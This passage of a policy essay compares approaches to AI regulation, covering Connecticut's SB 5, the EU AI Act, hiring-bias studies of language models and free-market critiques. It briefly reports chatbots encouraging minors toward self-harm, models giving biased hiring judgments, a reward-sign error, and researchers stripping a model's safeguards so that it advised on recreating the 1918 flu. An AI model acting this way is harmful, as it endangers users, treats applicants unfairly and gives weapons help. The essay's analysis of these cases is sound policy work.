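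The Netherlands lacked an effective check before the harm occurred. Amnesty International found that the tax authority had not assessed the model's effect on human rights before using it, and that the authority's own staff could not see why an applicant had received a high score. Privacy law already gave people some rights to information, but these were too limited or went unenforced. The case therefore supports impact assessments and explanations for government software more clearly than it supports new rules for private companies.

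### Bias in automated hiring

Researchers can submit the same résumé to hiring software twice under different names, a test no applicant can run. Gao, Jiang and Yan did this with 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They wrote pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level job advertisements. The profiles in each pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or White. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no to a phone interview.

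The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. An earlier field experiment had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction among human recruiters at 108 large American companies. But of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, while most later models favored women, one of them by 5.8 points.

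So the familiar claim that AI reproduces past discrimination against Black applicants is out of date for these models on this test. But names still affected the answers, and more often than the average gap suggests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or about 15 percent. Its overall gap was only 3 points because many of those differences canceled out, but that doesn't help an applicant who was wrongly rejected.

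Another experiment found bias in the other direction when models estimated salaries. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models, most of them older, 2,484 résumés in male and female versions for each of six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history but differed in name, pronouns and some descriptive wording. Every model estimated a higher average salary for the men, by 1 to 3 percent. Part of the gap came from words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When the researchers gave both versions the same wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

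A DeepSeek model in Gao and colleagues' study was more likely to advance women, while the one that Keita and colleagues tested estimated higher pay for men. An employer could therefore pass one bias test and fail another. The two studies also show that bias can change direction from one generation of models to the next, which supports repeated testing and a law that specifies what the tests must measure. Neither team tested a commercial hiring product or followed real applicants, so their work doesn't show how many people lose jobs because of this bias.

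### Chatbots and self-harm

For chatbots, the evidence includes individual cases described in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), a committee's summary of testimony on SB 5. Democratic state senators cited minors whose AI companions had encouraged or helped them to attempt suicide, and a murder-suicide in Greenwich that people had linked to chatbot use. A student group at Brown University pointed to the deaths of two young people. A professor at the University of Connecticut cited research suggesting that young people become emotionally attached to these products.

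Such cases show that a chatbot can fail in a way that endangers a child, but not how often this happens or whether companion chatbots increase self-harm overall. The committee's summary gives no rates. Lonely or depressed teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, so researchers would need to compare teenagers who use one with similar teenagers who don't. They would also need to count the conversations in which a chatbot persuaded someone to get help.

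A legislature doesn't need answers to all of these questions before acting. No company defends a product that helps a child plan a suicide, and requiring companies to detect such conversations is reasonable even if they are rare. Better evidence matters more for expensive or intrusive measures, such as banning AI companions for everyone under 18. Eight states did not wait for better evidence before suing OpenAI in October 2026, alleging, among other things, that its chatbot had hurt children (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

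### Connecticut's SB 5

Connecticut addressed several of these concerns in one statute. A broader bill on high-risk AI failed in 2025 after Governor Ned Lamont threatened to veto it because he feared it would hurt innovation. Its successor, SB 5, replaced the single framework with separate duties for particular uses (Future of Privacy Forum, *SB 5 in Five*). The House passed it 131–17 and the Senate 32–4 (frameworkbysettra, *The Framework Newsletter 05.05.2026*, 2026), and it became law on May 27, 2026 (Hunton, *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*). Those margins weaken the claim that only a short list of harms can win broad support.

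Suppose the retail chain described earlier, whose software marks down older applicants, operates in Connecticut. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the text of SB 5, requires a chain that deploys such a tool on or after October 1, 2027, to notify applicants in writing before making its hiring decision. The notice must give the tool's name and purpose, the kinds of personal data it analyzes, the sources of those data and how the tool will assess them. The vendor must give the chain the information it needs for the notice. Either company may withhold trade secrets but must disclose that it is doing so.

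The older applicants would then know that software had helped to judge them. They still wouldn't know that it marked down older people, because SB 5 doesn't require anyone to compare the scores of older and younger applicants, the kind of comparison that Gao and colleagues used to find bias. The law doesn't require a bias audit or risk assessment either. It encourages testing indirectly, because using an automated tool is no defense to a discrimination complaint and a court may consider how well and how recently the employer tested for bias. The law therefore addresses only half of the argument that victims cannot know.

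The rules on companion chatbots, which start on January 1, 2027, are more demanding. An operator must have a published protocol for detecting signs of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence and referring the user to help. If users could mistake the chatbot for a person, the operator must tell them otherwise, either continuously or at least once an hour for minors and every three hours for adults. An operator that knows a user is a minor, or has grounds to suspect it, must also take measures to stop the chatbot from:

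- encouraging self-harm, violence, disordered eating or illegal drinking or drug use;
- engaging in romantic or sexual conversation;
- pretending to be lonely or hurt when the child wants to leave;
- urging the child to keep secrets from a parent.

These duties fall on the company that offers the companion. The law exempts a laboratory that supplies the underlying model to another company, to the extent that the laboratory doesn't solely determine how people will use the model. It also exempts customer service bots, most voice assistants and many educational tools.

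SB 5 borrows most of California's definition of catastrophic risk but uses it only to protect whistleblowers. Frontier developers may not punish employees who reasonably report a specific and substantial danger from such a risk. Large developers must set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027, and share reports with their directors at least quarterly, except with any director accused in the report. They don't have to publish a safety framework or report incidents to the state. The largest penalty is $1,000 per violation, a thousandth of California's maximum under SB 53.

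The law does least about lost jobs. The federal WARN Act already requires employers to give advance notice of large layoffs. Since October 1, 2026, employers filing these notices in Connecticut have also had to disclose whether the layoffs relate to AI "or other technological changes" (Holland & Knight, 2026). The disclosure gives workers no extra pay or protection. The committee wanted the information to guide later policy, but if employers can give one answer for AI and every other new technology, the state may not learn how many jobs AI has displaced.

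Only the attorney general can enforce the hiring and chatbot rules. Several unions, including the Connecticut AFL-CIO, had asked for a private right of action, which would let workers sue, and the AFL-CIO also wanted impact assessments before any employer used a hiring tool. SB 5 is broad, but its requirements are fairly light. Other states have been stricter about children. A California law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits, and a New York law signed in October could lead to the shutdown of a chatbot that violates it, Levy reports.

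### Objections and replies

Critics of SB 5 said companies could not know what it required. NetChoice, a technology trade group, called several standards in the March 2026 draft unconstitutionally vague. The New England Connectivity and Telecommunications Association said the same of the rule that covered hiring tools if they were a "substantial factor" in a decision. It also saw no clear standard for testing bias. The enacted law defines a substantial factor as one that "meaningfully alters" the outcome, and it doesn't require testing. But Future of Privacy Forum notes that the law doesn't define "inappropriate emotional dependence", "disordered eating" or "evidence-based methods". Chatbot developers have to turn such phrases into instructions for software that holds millions of different conversations, so the objection still applies to these terms.

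The telecommunications group proposed to solve the problem by covering only decisions that no person oversees. That would make the law clearer but leave a large gap, because it would exclude cases like the Dutch one, where officials used the risk model but could not explain its scores.

Business groups also warned about costs. The Connecticut Restaurant and Hospitality Association described the burden on a small bistro, and LeadingAge, which represents care providers for older people, said its members were already short of staff and money. Many of these objections concerned parts of the draft that are not in the final law. The American Staffing Association, for example, said its members could not let applicants opt out of automated screening or send them a notice after each decision, and the law requires neither. It also excludes software that only schedules shifts. A small employer can contract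 with its vendor to handle the notices, and the attorney general may give employers 60 days to correct violations committed before 2028. However, the hiring provisions do not exempt small firms, so a bistro that buys a screening tool has the same duties as a national chain.

Doubts about causation affect each part of the law differently. A dead teenager's family may be unable to prove that a chatbot caused the suicide, and an employer may not know whether AI or weak sales led to a layoff. But legislators can require a precaution on weaker evidence than a court would need to award damages, if the precaution costs little. Sending a suicidal user to a crisis line is such a precaution. The layoff notice is meant to collect better evidence.

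The free-speech objection could be the most serious threat to laws of this kind. NetChoice argued that the draft's age restrictions raised First Amendment problems, and Chamber of Progress, another technology group, said that protecting minors would push companies to collect data on everyone's age. xAI has challenged Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law on First Amendment grounds, and the state has since repealed much of that law (EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026)).

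SB 5's supporters can reply that its chatbot rules don't expressly require anyone to prove their age, and that telling users they are talking to a machine is a plain statement of fact. Their reply is weaker for the law's social media provisions, which require platforms to determine who is a minor. Those provisions also limit children to an hour a day of personalized recommendations by default and require a health warning. Future of Privacy Forum reports that courts recently blocked a comparable time limit in Virginia and a social media warning law in Colorado. A legislature that covers many harms in one statute may therefore have to defend some parts that are much less likely than others to survive in court.

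### Whether talk of catastrophe serves the industry

AI companies have mostly been unhappy with laws confined to catastrophe, which they should have welcomed if they had promoted fears of catastrophe to avoid regulation. OpenAI, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement, opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Senator Wiener in August 2024. Business groups criticized parts of SB 53, a much milder bill. One of those groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, also testified against SB 5. According to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary, the association objected to the definitions of "foundation model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", although the frontier section of the final law does little more than protect whistleblowers.

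Other evidence fits the charge better. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which it said required little new of the company, and OpenAI's blueprint would replace the state frontier laws with a single federal one. Companies accept catastrophe laws more readily when the duties are light, or when one national rule would replace several state ones. One would expect this whether or not they sincerely fear extinction. Anthropic later called for the government to be able to block dangerous models, which is harder to explain as a way of avoiding regulation, though a large company could also benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

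The milder version of the charge is right, since a law confined to frontier models doesn't cover most AI products. But the Connecticut testimony suggests that critics may have misjudged who benefits. Much of the resistance to the hiring rules came from restaurants, hospitals, colleges, staffing agencies and care homes, which use AI but don't build frontier models. A catastrophe-only law would regulate only the laboratories that warned of extinction and would place no AI-specific duties on these other organizations.

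## The case for covering both in one framework

Some legal scholars think governments don't have to choose between addressing catastrophic risks and addressing narrower harms. They want governments to regulate AI as a technology, from a model's design to its use, so that one body of law covers both biased hiring tools and models that could help make a weapon.

Supporters of a single framework argue that governments should act against both catastrophic risks and narrower harms, and that one framework would do this better than a collection of separate laws. Many supporters of narrower laws would accept the first claim, but people can want both kinds of rule and still doubt that they belong in one statute.

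### The false-choice argument

The quarrel over AI's present and future harms spread from social media to scientific journals and newspapers. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), the American law professors Matthew Tokson, Yonathan Arbel and Albert Lin warned that it could leave both sides without the rules they wanted, because legislators are unlikely to pass strong laws if the people asking for them can't agree on why AI is dangerous. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin), a longer law review article, sets out the full reasoning.

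Arbel and colleagues trace both kinds of harm to the way developers build AI. Developers train a modern model toward a goal instead of programming it line by line, and it can pick up abilities they did not plan and cannot easily find by inspecting its numbers. The goal they give it may also differ from the one they have in mind. Amazon's hiring algorithm marked women down because it learned from past decisions in which men had done better. At OpenAI, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while a language model was training on human ratings, so the model learned to write the sexually explicit text that raters liked least. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the training had finished. Arbel and colleagues think regulators should treat such an error as a major accident, because some mistakes in training may be impossible to fix afterwards.

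The common cause explains only some of the harms. A logistic regression can discriminate even though anyone can read its formula, because the problem is in its data or in what the employer chose to predict. And if someone uses a well-tested model to plan an attack, the model may be helping as its developer trained it to. The argument is strongest for large models, which can be biased and dangerous for related reasons.

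Many legal tools would also serve both purposes. Tokson and colleagues give the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A company that does this to catch toxic answers may also learn how easily users can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. Screening before release could stop a discriminatory system or a dangerous one. Liability for accidents, such as self-driving car crashes, gives companies a reason to test models carefully in each new setting.

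Legislators could write a single testing duty for both catastrophic risks and narrower harms, but regulators would still need separate tests to enforce it. An auditor who submits paired résumés to check for hiring bias, for example, learns nothing about whether the model can help make a pathogen.

Tokson and colleagues also expect rules for today's harms to make later harms easier to regulate. Once a law exists, legislators can amend it to meet a new danger instead of starting again. Fear of catastrophe may in turn bring money and votes from people who have never worried much about discrimination or privacy. This is plausible, but it depends on the early laws staying in force, and Colorado has already repealed much of its algorithmic discrimination law.

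The points so far favor addressing both kinds of harm, and Arbel and colleagues give other reasons to do so in one framework. Writing a separate law for each risk may be slow and expensive, and may leave gaps. Regulators also can't monitor every use of a general-purpose model. In one experiment, researchers spent about $200 to remove the safeguards from a model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million, and the altered model gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making such a weapon. Rules on the technology itself may also cover harms that legislators have not foreseen.

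They conclude that regulators should approve AI systems in advance. A company might need a licence before it develops a new system or applies one in a new context, and would have to justify doing so on grounds such as safety, accuracy and nondiscrimination. This proposal is very strict as well as broad, but a government could adopt its broad scope without requiring licences.

The article also concedes that some rules should address only one kind of harm. Legislatures can pass one law against AI discrimination and another against self-improving AI, and the article finds no reason why either should interfere with the other. California and New York have since each enacted a frontier AI law and then a separate law on children and chatbots. This supports the claim that legislators don't have to choose between the two kinds of harm, but it also suggests that they can address both without a single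 framework.

### Harm to institutions

Laws about individual victims and laws about mass casualties can both miss damage to a society's institutions. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, takes its title from the writer Nassim Taleb's term for events that are hard to predict, do enormous damage and seem easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 recession. Kolt applies the idea to AI systems that millions of people use. They might fill public sources of information with errors, shift political opinion, or fail while running critical infrastructure. In a small early example, Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT because they looked reliable but were often wrong, and there were too many for the site to check each one.

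Damage of this kind may leave no identifiable victim to sue and may kill nobody, so neither a hiring rule nor SB 53 would cover it. Kolt does not expect the market to prevent it either, because AI companies compete to release better models and don't pay for harm spread thinly across society. He found the same gap in rules governments were drafting at the time. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights addressed its principles to "you", the individual, and a Canadian bill defined harm as injury or loss to an individual.

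Kolt considers individual protections necessary and wants to add an explicit aim of anticipating large-scale harm. Under his proposal, regulators would also give extra weight to the worst outcomes when comparing costs and benefits. But he rejects the strictest form of precaution because it ignores what people lose by doing without a useful technology.

This would be hard to write into a statute. A developer can test whether its model helps with pathogens, but nobody has a comparable test for the decline of public debate. A court would also struggle to trace a change in political opinion to one company. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms may also make other existential risks worse, but a regulator would still have to work out which harms do.

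### Whether the two concerns compete

If attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other, there is a real choice to make between them. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI posed risks today. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, critics who make this complaint have to show that talk of extinction caused something, such as the surge of investment in AI, and that this drew effort away from present harms. The popularity of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge. But the analysis accepts that talk of extinction could distract people if it is very abstract and openly plays down current harms.

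Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the complaint on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential dangers, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and introductions from real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

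Participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of outcome. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. Asterisks mark effects that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
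| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the existential headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harm should have fallen, but only one did. In May, participants who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower, which just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce this result. Participants in June also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

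These experiments are good, but they address a limited question. Participants rated each harm separately, so they could give both a nine, whereas a legislator with time for one more hearing has to choose a subject. Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

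Polls measure what people fear better than which harms they want the law to cover, since someone who worries about a harm may not want a new law against it. In the Zurich experiments, the most pressing concerns included bias, misinformation and job losses. Arbel and colleagues cite two American polls from 2023 on extinction. In one, 46 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause extinction. In the other, only 9 percent considered the risk moderate or higher over the next ten years, and 22 percent over the next fifty. The answers seem to depend heavily on the question.

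Researchers in AI safety and in AI ethics, the field that studies bias and other present harms, mostly ignore each other in print rather than fight over priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from research on AI safety. A language model scored how seriously each paper dealt with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. It classed 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Of the remaining 163, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without really joining them, 59 connected them, and 32 contained attacks on the other field's framing. Such attacks were more than four times as likely in ethics papers as in safety papers.

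A paper on measuring bias has no particular reason to discuss runaway AI, so the large figure is less alarming than it looks. The figure is also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves, their scores matched the model's only moderately at first, and they revised some of their own after reading the model's reasons. They describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources such as attention and funding, but they did not study who receives the funding.

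Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about systems that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. They also point out that one field's safeguards can undermine the other's, citing research in which methods for reducing toxic language biased models against marginalized groups. A regulator that measured only toxicity would judge those methods successful. Such conflicts may be a better reason to consider the harms together than the hope that one test will work for both.

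None of this research measures competition for legislative time or agency staff, where some competition seems likely. Committees can hold only so many hearings, and some politicians regard attention as scarce. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The drafters of Connecticut's SB 5 asked little of frontier developers. They may have had too little political support left to ask for more, or they may have cared more about other things. Agencies may need different experts for the two kinds of work, but they pay them all from the same budget.

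### How the EU's AI Act combines them

The European Union's AI Act is the fullest working example of a single framework. The European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by the risks of their use. The Council and the European Parliament then added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, according to *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), a briefing by the Parliament's research service. The lawmakers extended rules for everyday harms to more capable systems, roughly as Tokson and colleagues recommend, but did so before the law passed.

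The act bans some uses of AI. Employers, for example, may not use it to infer workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. In 2026 lawmakers added two bans, including one on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026).

High-risk uses remain legal but carry heavy duties. They include software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or public benefits, and can include AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device. The supplier must manage the system's risks, check its data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate and secure. The Dutch benefits model would probably have counted as high-risk. The tax authority would then have had to assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before using it, a check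 that Amnesty International found missing.

For general-purpose models, the act bases its rules on capability instead of use. All developers of these models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. The act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

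Systemic risk is much broader than catastrophic risk in SB 53. It includes serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread widely, and it doesn't require a minimum number of deaths. The damage to institutions that Kolt describes could therefore qualify, at least under the definition as written.

| Part of the act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2, 2025; the two added bans from December 2, 2026 |
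| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) |

If the retail chain with the biased hiring tool operated in Europe, one statute would cover the laboratory, the vendor and the chain. It would also link them by requiring the developer of a general-purpose model to tell companies building on it what the model can and cannot do. The vendor could use that information in its own risk assessment. Separate state laws on hiring and frontier AI do not provide this link.

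The act would still give some harms little attention. It doesn't list companionship as a high-risk use, though a companion chatbot for teenagers would have to disclose that it is a machine, and the bans might apply if it manipulated a child severely enough. The act also does very little about lost jobs.

### The dispute over the Code of Practice

The broad definition of systemic risk did not specify which risks every developer must assess. The Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, which developers can sign and follow to help demonstrate compliance.

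Large-scale discrimination was on the main list of risks in the first draft of the code, in November 2024. In the third draft, in March 2025, the experts moved it to a list of additional risks for developers to consider. Civil society groups objected that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act complained that the code was narrowing the law they had agreed. There was also a case for the shorter list, because discrimination depends heavily on where people use a system, so the rules on high-risk uses may address it better than a test of the underlying model.

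The final code, published in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a process for identifying other systemic risks, with examples that include threats to privacy and nondiscrimination. The company initially judges whether its model poses these other risks.

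So the argument over scope recurred within the broad framework, and the experts settled on a mandatory list close to California's, plus manipulation. The case for leaving discrimination to the high-risk rules has since weakened, because those rules have not yet taken effect.

### Why the high-risk duties are late

The high-risk duties rely on harmonised standards, which are detailed technical specifications. Companies that follow them are legally presumed to comply with the duties. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two European standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

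Lawmakers responded with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the duties for uses such as hiring by 16 months and those for regulated products by 12. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the act, records that the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. The amendments left in place every rule already in force. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

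The rules on general-purpose models kept to their timetable and became enforceable on August 2 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). European regulators can now enforce duties about weapons and loss of control, but an applicant rejected by a biased tool must wait until December 2027 for the act's high-risk protections. Existing discrimination and privacy law still applies in the meantime.

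### Slowness and loss of focus

Critics see the delay as evidence that a framework covering so much will be slow and demand too much. Vera Lúcia Raposo, writing in a forum on constitutional law, had already argued that the act overregulates high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. California's SB 53, a narrow law, took effect about three months after the governor signed it, while the AI Act will not apply in full until 2028, seven years after the Commission proposed it.

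Kolt, who wants wider rules, shares part of this criticism. He called the procedure for updating the act's list of high-risk uses cumbersome. He also doubted that the act's requirement for human oversight could work on a large scale, since paying people to monitor automated professional services could make those services too expensive for the people who most need cheap ones.

The European record doesn't show, however, that combining catastrophic and everyday harms caused the delay. The standards that held up the high-risk duties cover subjects such as data quality and record-keeping across many industries, and a law confined to everyday harms would have needed them too. SB 53 was quick partly because it requires companies to write their own safety frameworks, so California didn't have to wait for technical standards. Much of the difference in speed therefore comes from how detailed the duties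 are.

Supporters can also answer that a single framework does not require a single regulator. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models while national authorities handle most high-risk systems. Kolt would go further and have several regulators compete, because a single agency may favor uniformity and adopt the interests of established companies. He would also have regulators run experiments, such as paying outsiders to find flaws in AI systems, randomly varying the rewards they are offered, and then planting flaws to see whether anyone finds them.

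This might make a broad framework quicker to adapt. But regulators responsible for different subjects may each assume that another is handling a problem, which would bring back the gaps that Arbel and colleagues wanted a single framework to close.

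## The case for relying on existing law instead of AI-specific rules

Unlike supporters of narrow, broad or combined AI laws, writers at several free-market research groups think AI mostly doesn't need its own laws. These groups include the Cato Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, the R Street Institute and the International Center for Law & Economics. Their writers argue that fraud, discrimination and negligence are illegal whatever tool a person uses, and that legislators should add AI-specific rules only after someone has shown that existing law fails.

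Few supporters of relying on existing law oppose every new rule. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Cato's Huddleston (2026) argues that people should be free to use AI as they like and that governments should respond narrowly to particular problems such as cybersecurity. *Rules for Robots*, a 2023 policy paper from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, allows stronger measures against existential risks if someone shows that the danger is large enough. SIIA (2023), a software industry association, told NTIA that existing law has gaps. It supported extra duties for high-risk uses if each industry's regulator chose them, but opposed compulsory outside audits for all AI systems. These supporters share a presumption against AI-specific rules but disagree about how much evidence should overturn it.

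### Conduct instead of tools

A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues for technology-neutral law, which punishes bad outcomes however someone brings them about. For example, the law already forbids killing people, whether the killer uses a hammer, a car or a machine that runs AI. Much US law already works this way. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans employment discrimination whether or not the employer uses software. Adam Thierer of R Street, testifying to a House committee, also listed consumer protection law, product recalls, liability for defective products and the common law, which judges develop through their decisions.

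Under this approach, the retail chain whose software marks down older applicants could face an age discrimination claim, just as it could if a manager had marked them down. Nobody would need to define AI, and the chain couldn't escape the rule by changing tools. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, give an example from farming of what can happen when a rule targets a specific technology. European law on genetically modified crops covered those altered with recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may create crops that are at least as risky.

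Neutral laws also tend to apply after harm occurs. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* counts this as an advantage, because companies can try new products without first asking permission. On this view, the difficulty is enforcing old laws in new settings, and AI-specific statutes would not remove it.

The argument is persuasive for harms that a court can repair, but a ban on murder offers little protection against someone who releases a pathogen. AEI's commentary calls the chance that AI will kill people "a tiny but grossly hyped possibility". Existing law may be enough if that estimate is right, but if it is wrong, punishment under technology-neutral laws will come too late. The case against frontier laws therefore depends more on the size of the risk than on any principle about regulating tools.

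### Rules that come too early

Huddleston compares predicting AI's future in 2026 to predicting the internet's in 1996. She worries that detailed rules will suit today's products and prevent better ones, and she blames Europe's data protection law for keeping some early AI products off the market there. The International Center for Law & Economics warns of "targeting errors", where a rule forbids useful things but misses the harm it was meant to stop.

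AI-specific rules can require information that some developers can't provide. Wang and colleagues found an example in New Mexico's HB 60, which defined AI broadly enough to include systems that write text, but required companies to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can list the factors in a credit score, but the developer of a chatbot trained on billions of documents has no comparable list.

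*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, recommends letting courts adapt old principles case by case. It argues that technological forecasts are unreliable and that early statutes invite regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its own regulators. But a judge can't act until someone who has been harmed, or is about to be, sues, and a precedent can become as outdated as a statute. Legislators can also plan for change, as California did by ordering a yearly review of SB 53's definitions.

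The Competitive Enterprise Institute offers a test for whether a rule is premature. Under this test, regulators should show that a problem exists, define the result they want, and list and rank the possible solutions. The test follows procedures that US agencies have used for decades, and it suits biased hiring, where researchers can measure the problem. It suits catastrophic risk less well because the institute wants evidence that a problem is substantial and usually systemic. That requirement raises the evidence dilemma, in which regulators must either act on limited evidence or wait for more and risk acting too late.

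### Fifty sets of rules

State legislatures have been adopting AI laws on very different subjects. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank, reports that 13 states had adopted 14 measures in their 2026 sessions by March 20. Indiana restricted health insurers' use of AI, Vermont required labels on AI videos of political candidates, and New York barred its state and local governments from using AI to displace government workers.

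A national company has to check which of these laws apply to it. Complying with the strictest one may not be enough, because the laws follow different models. Huddleston makes this point about state privacy laws in a passage quoted in Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026). Yet the laws cover activities as different as selling health insurance, making campaign videos and running a state agency, and few companies do all three, so a count of laws exaggerates the burden on any one business. State laws can also converge, as New York's did when legislators rewrote the RAISE Act to follow SB 53.

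Avoiding fifty different state AI regimes is also not enough reason to rely on existing law. One federal AI law would avoid them just as effectively as having no AI laws. Existing law already varies by state, because each state has its own consumer protection statutes and its own rules on negligence and defective products.

The point about company size is stronger, because reading a statute and documenting compliance costs about as much for a firm with a hundred customers as for one with a hundred million. Large firms can spread that expense more easily. Truth on the Market cites a 2022 estimate that 33 percent fewer new apps than expected entered the European market after the data protection law took effect. Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting small firms. SB 53 largely does this but Connecticut's hiring rules don't, so the objection applies more to the hiring rules than to the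 frontier laws.

### Resilience instead of control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dislike licences for powerful models, as the free-market groups do, but don't share those groups' trust in existing law. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new tools slowly. They doubt that governments can keep capable models out of the wrong hands for long. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe in isolation, since a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster.

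Narayanan and Kapoor reject controls on who may build or obtain a model. They would rather strengthen defences where an attack would do its damage, for example by filtering fraudulent emails and finding software flaws before criminals do, an approach they call resilience. It requires public money and some AI-specific rules, and they support transparency requirements for high-stakes systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They could therefore accept much of what SB 53 requires.

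### When a rule should single out a model

Wang and colleagues prefer rules about what people do with AI and what results from it. They would let regulators select systems by technical features, such as the computing power used in training, only as a last resort and only if three conditions hold:

- technology-neutral regulation is demonstrably impractical for the risk;
- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology's existence and configuration;
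- the benefits of a technology-specific rule outweigh its harms.

Help with biological weapons is the most likely to meet them. Technology-neutral law can help prevent an attack as well as punish one, because governments can license researchers who handle dangerous pathogens, inspect laboratories and screen orders for biological materials. Wang and colleagues follow the "risk chain" from an attacker's intention through a pathogen's genome to a live culture and its release. A chatbot's advice doesn't supply the materials or equipment, and they think the physical barriers will probably hold. But they also describe how AI could weaken those barriers by combining several stages into one or finding a recipe that uses ingredients nobody controls. Neutral rules become impractical to the extent that this happens.

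The danger is severe. To determine whether it is plausible and attributable to the model, researchers have to measure how much the model adds to what an attacker could learn elsewhere. The balance of benefits depends on the rule. Testing a few large models for help with pathogens is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent, while blocking most questions about biology would hinder medical research. Wang and colleagues conclude that catastrophic risk calls for some technology-specific regulation. But they criticize SB 1047 for requiring developers to judge whether a model could cause critical harm, since the answer depends on how people later use it.

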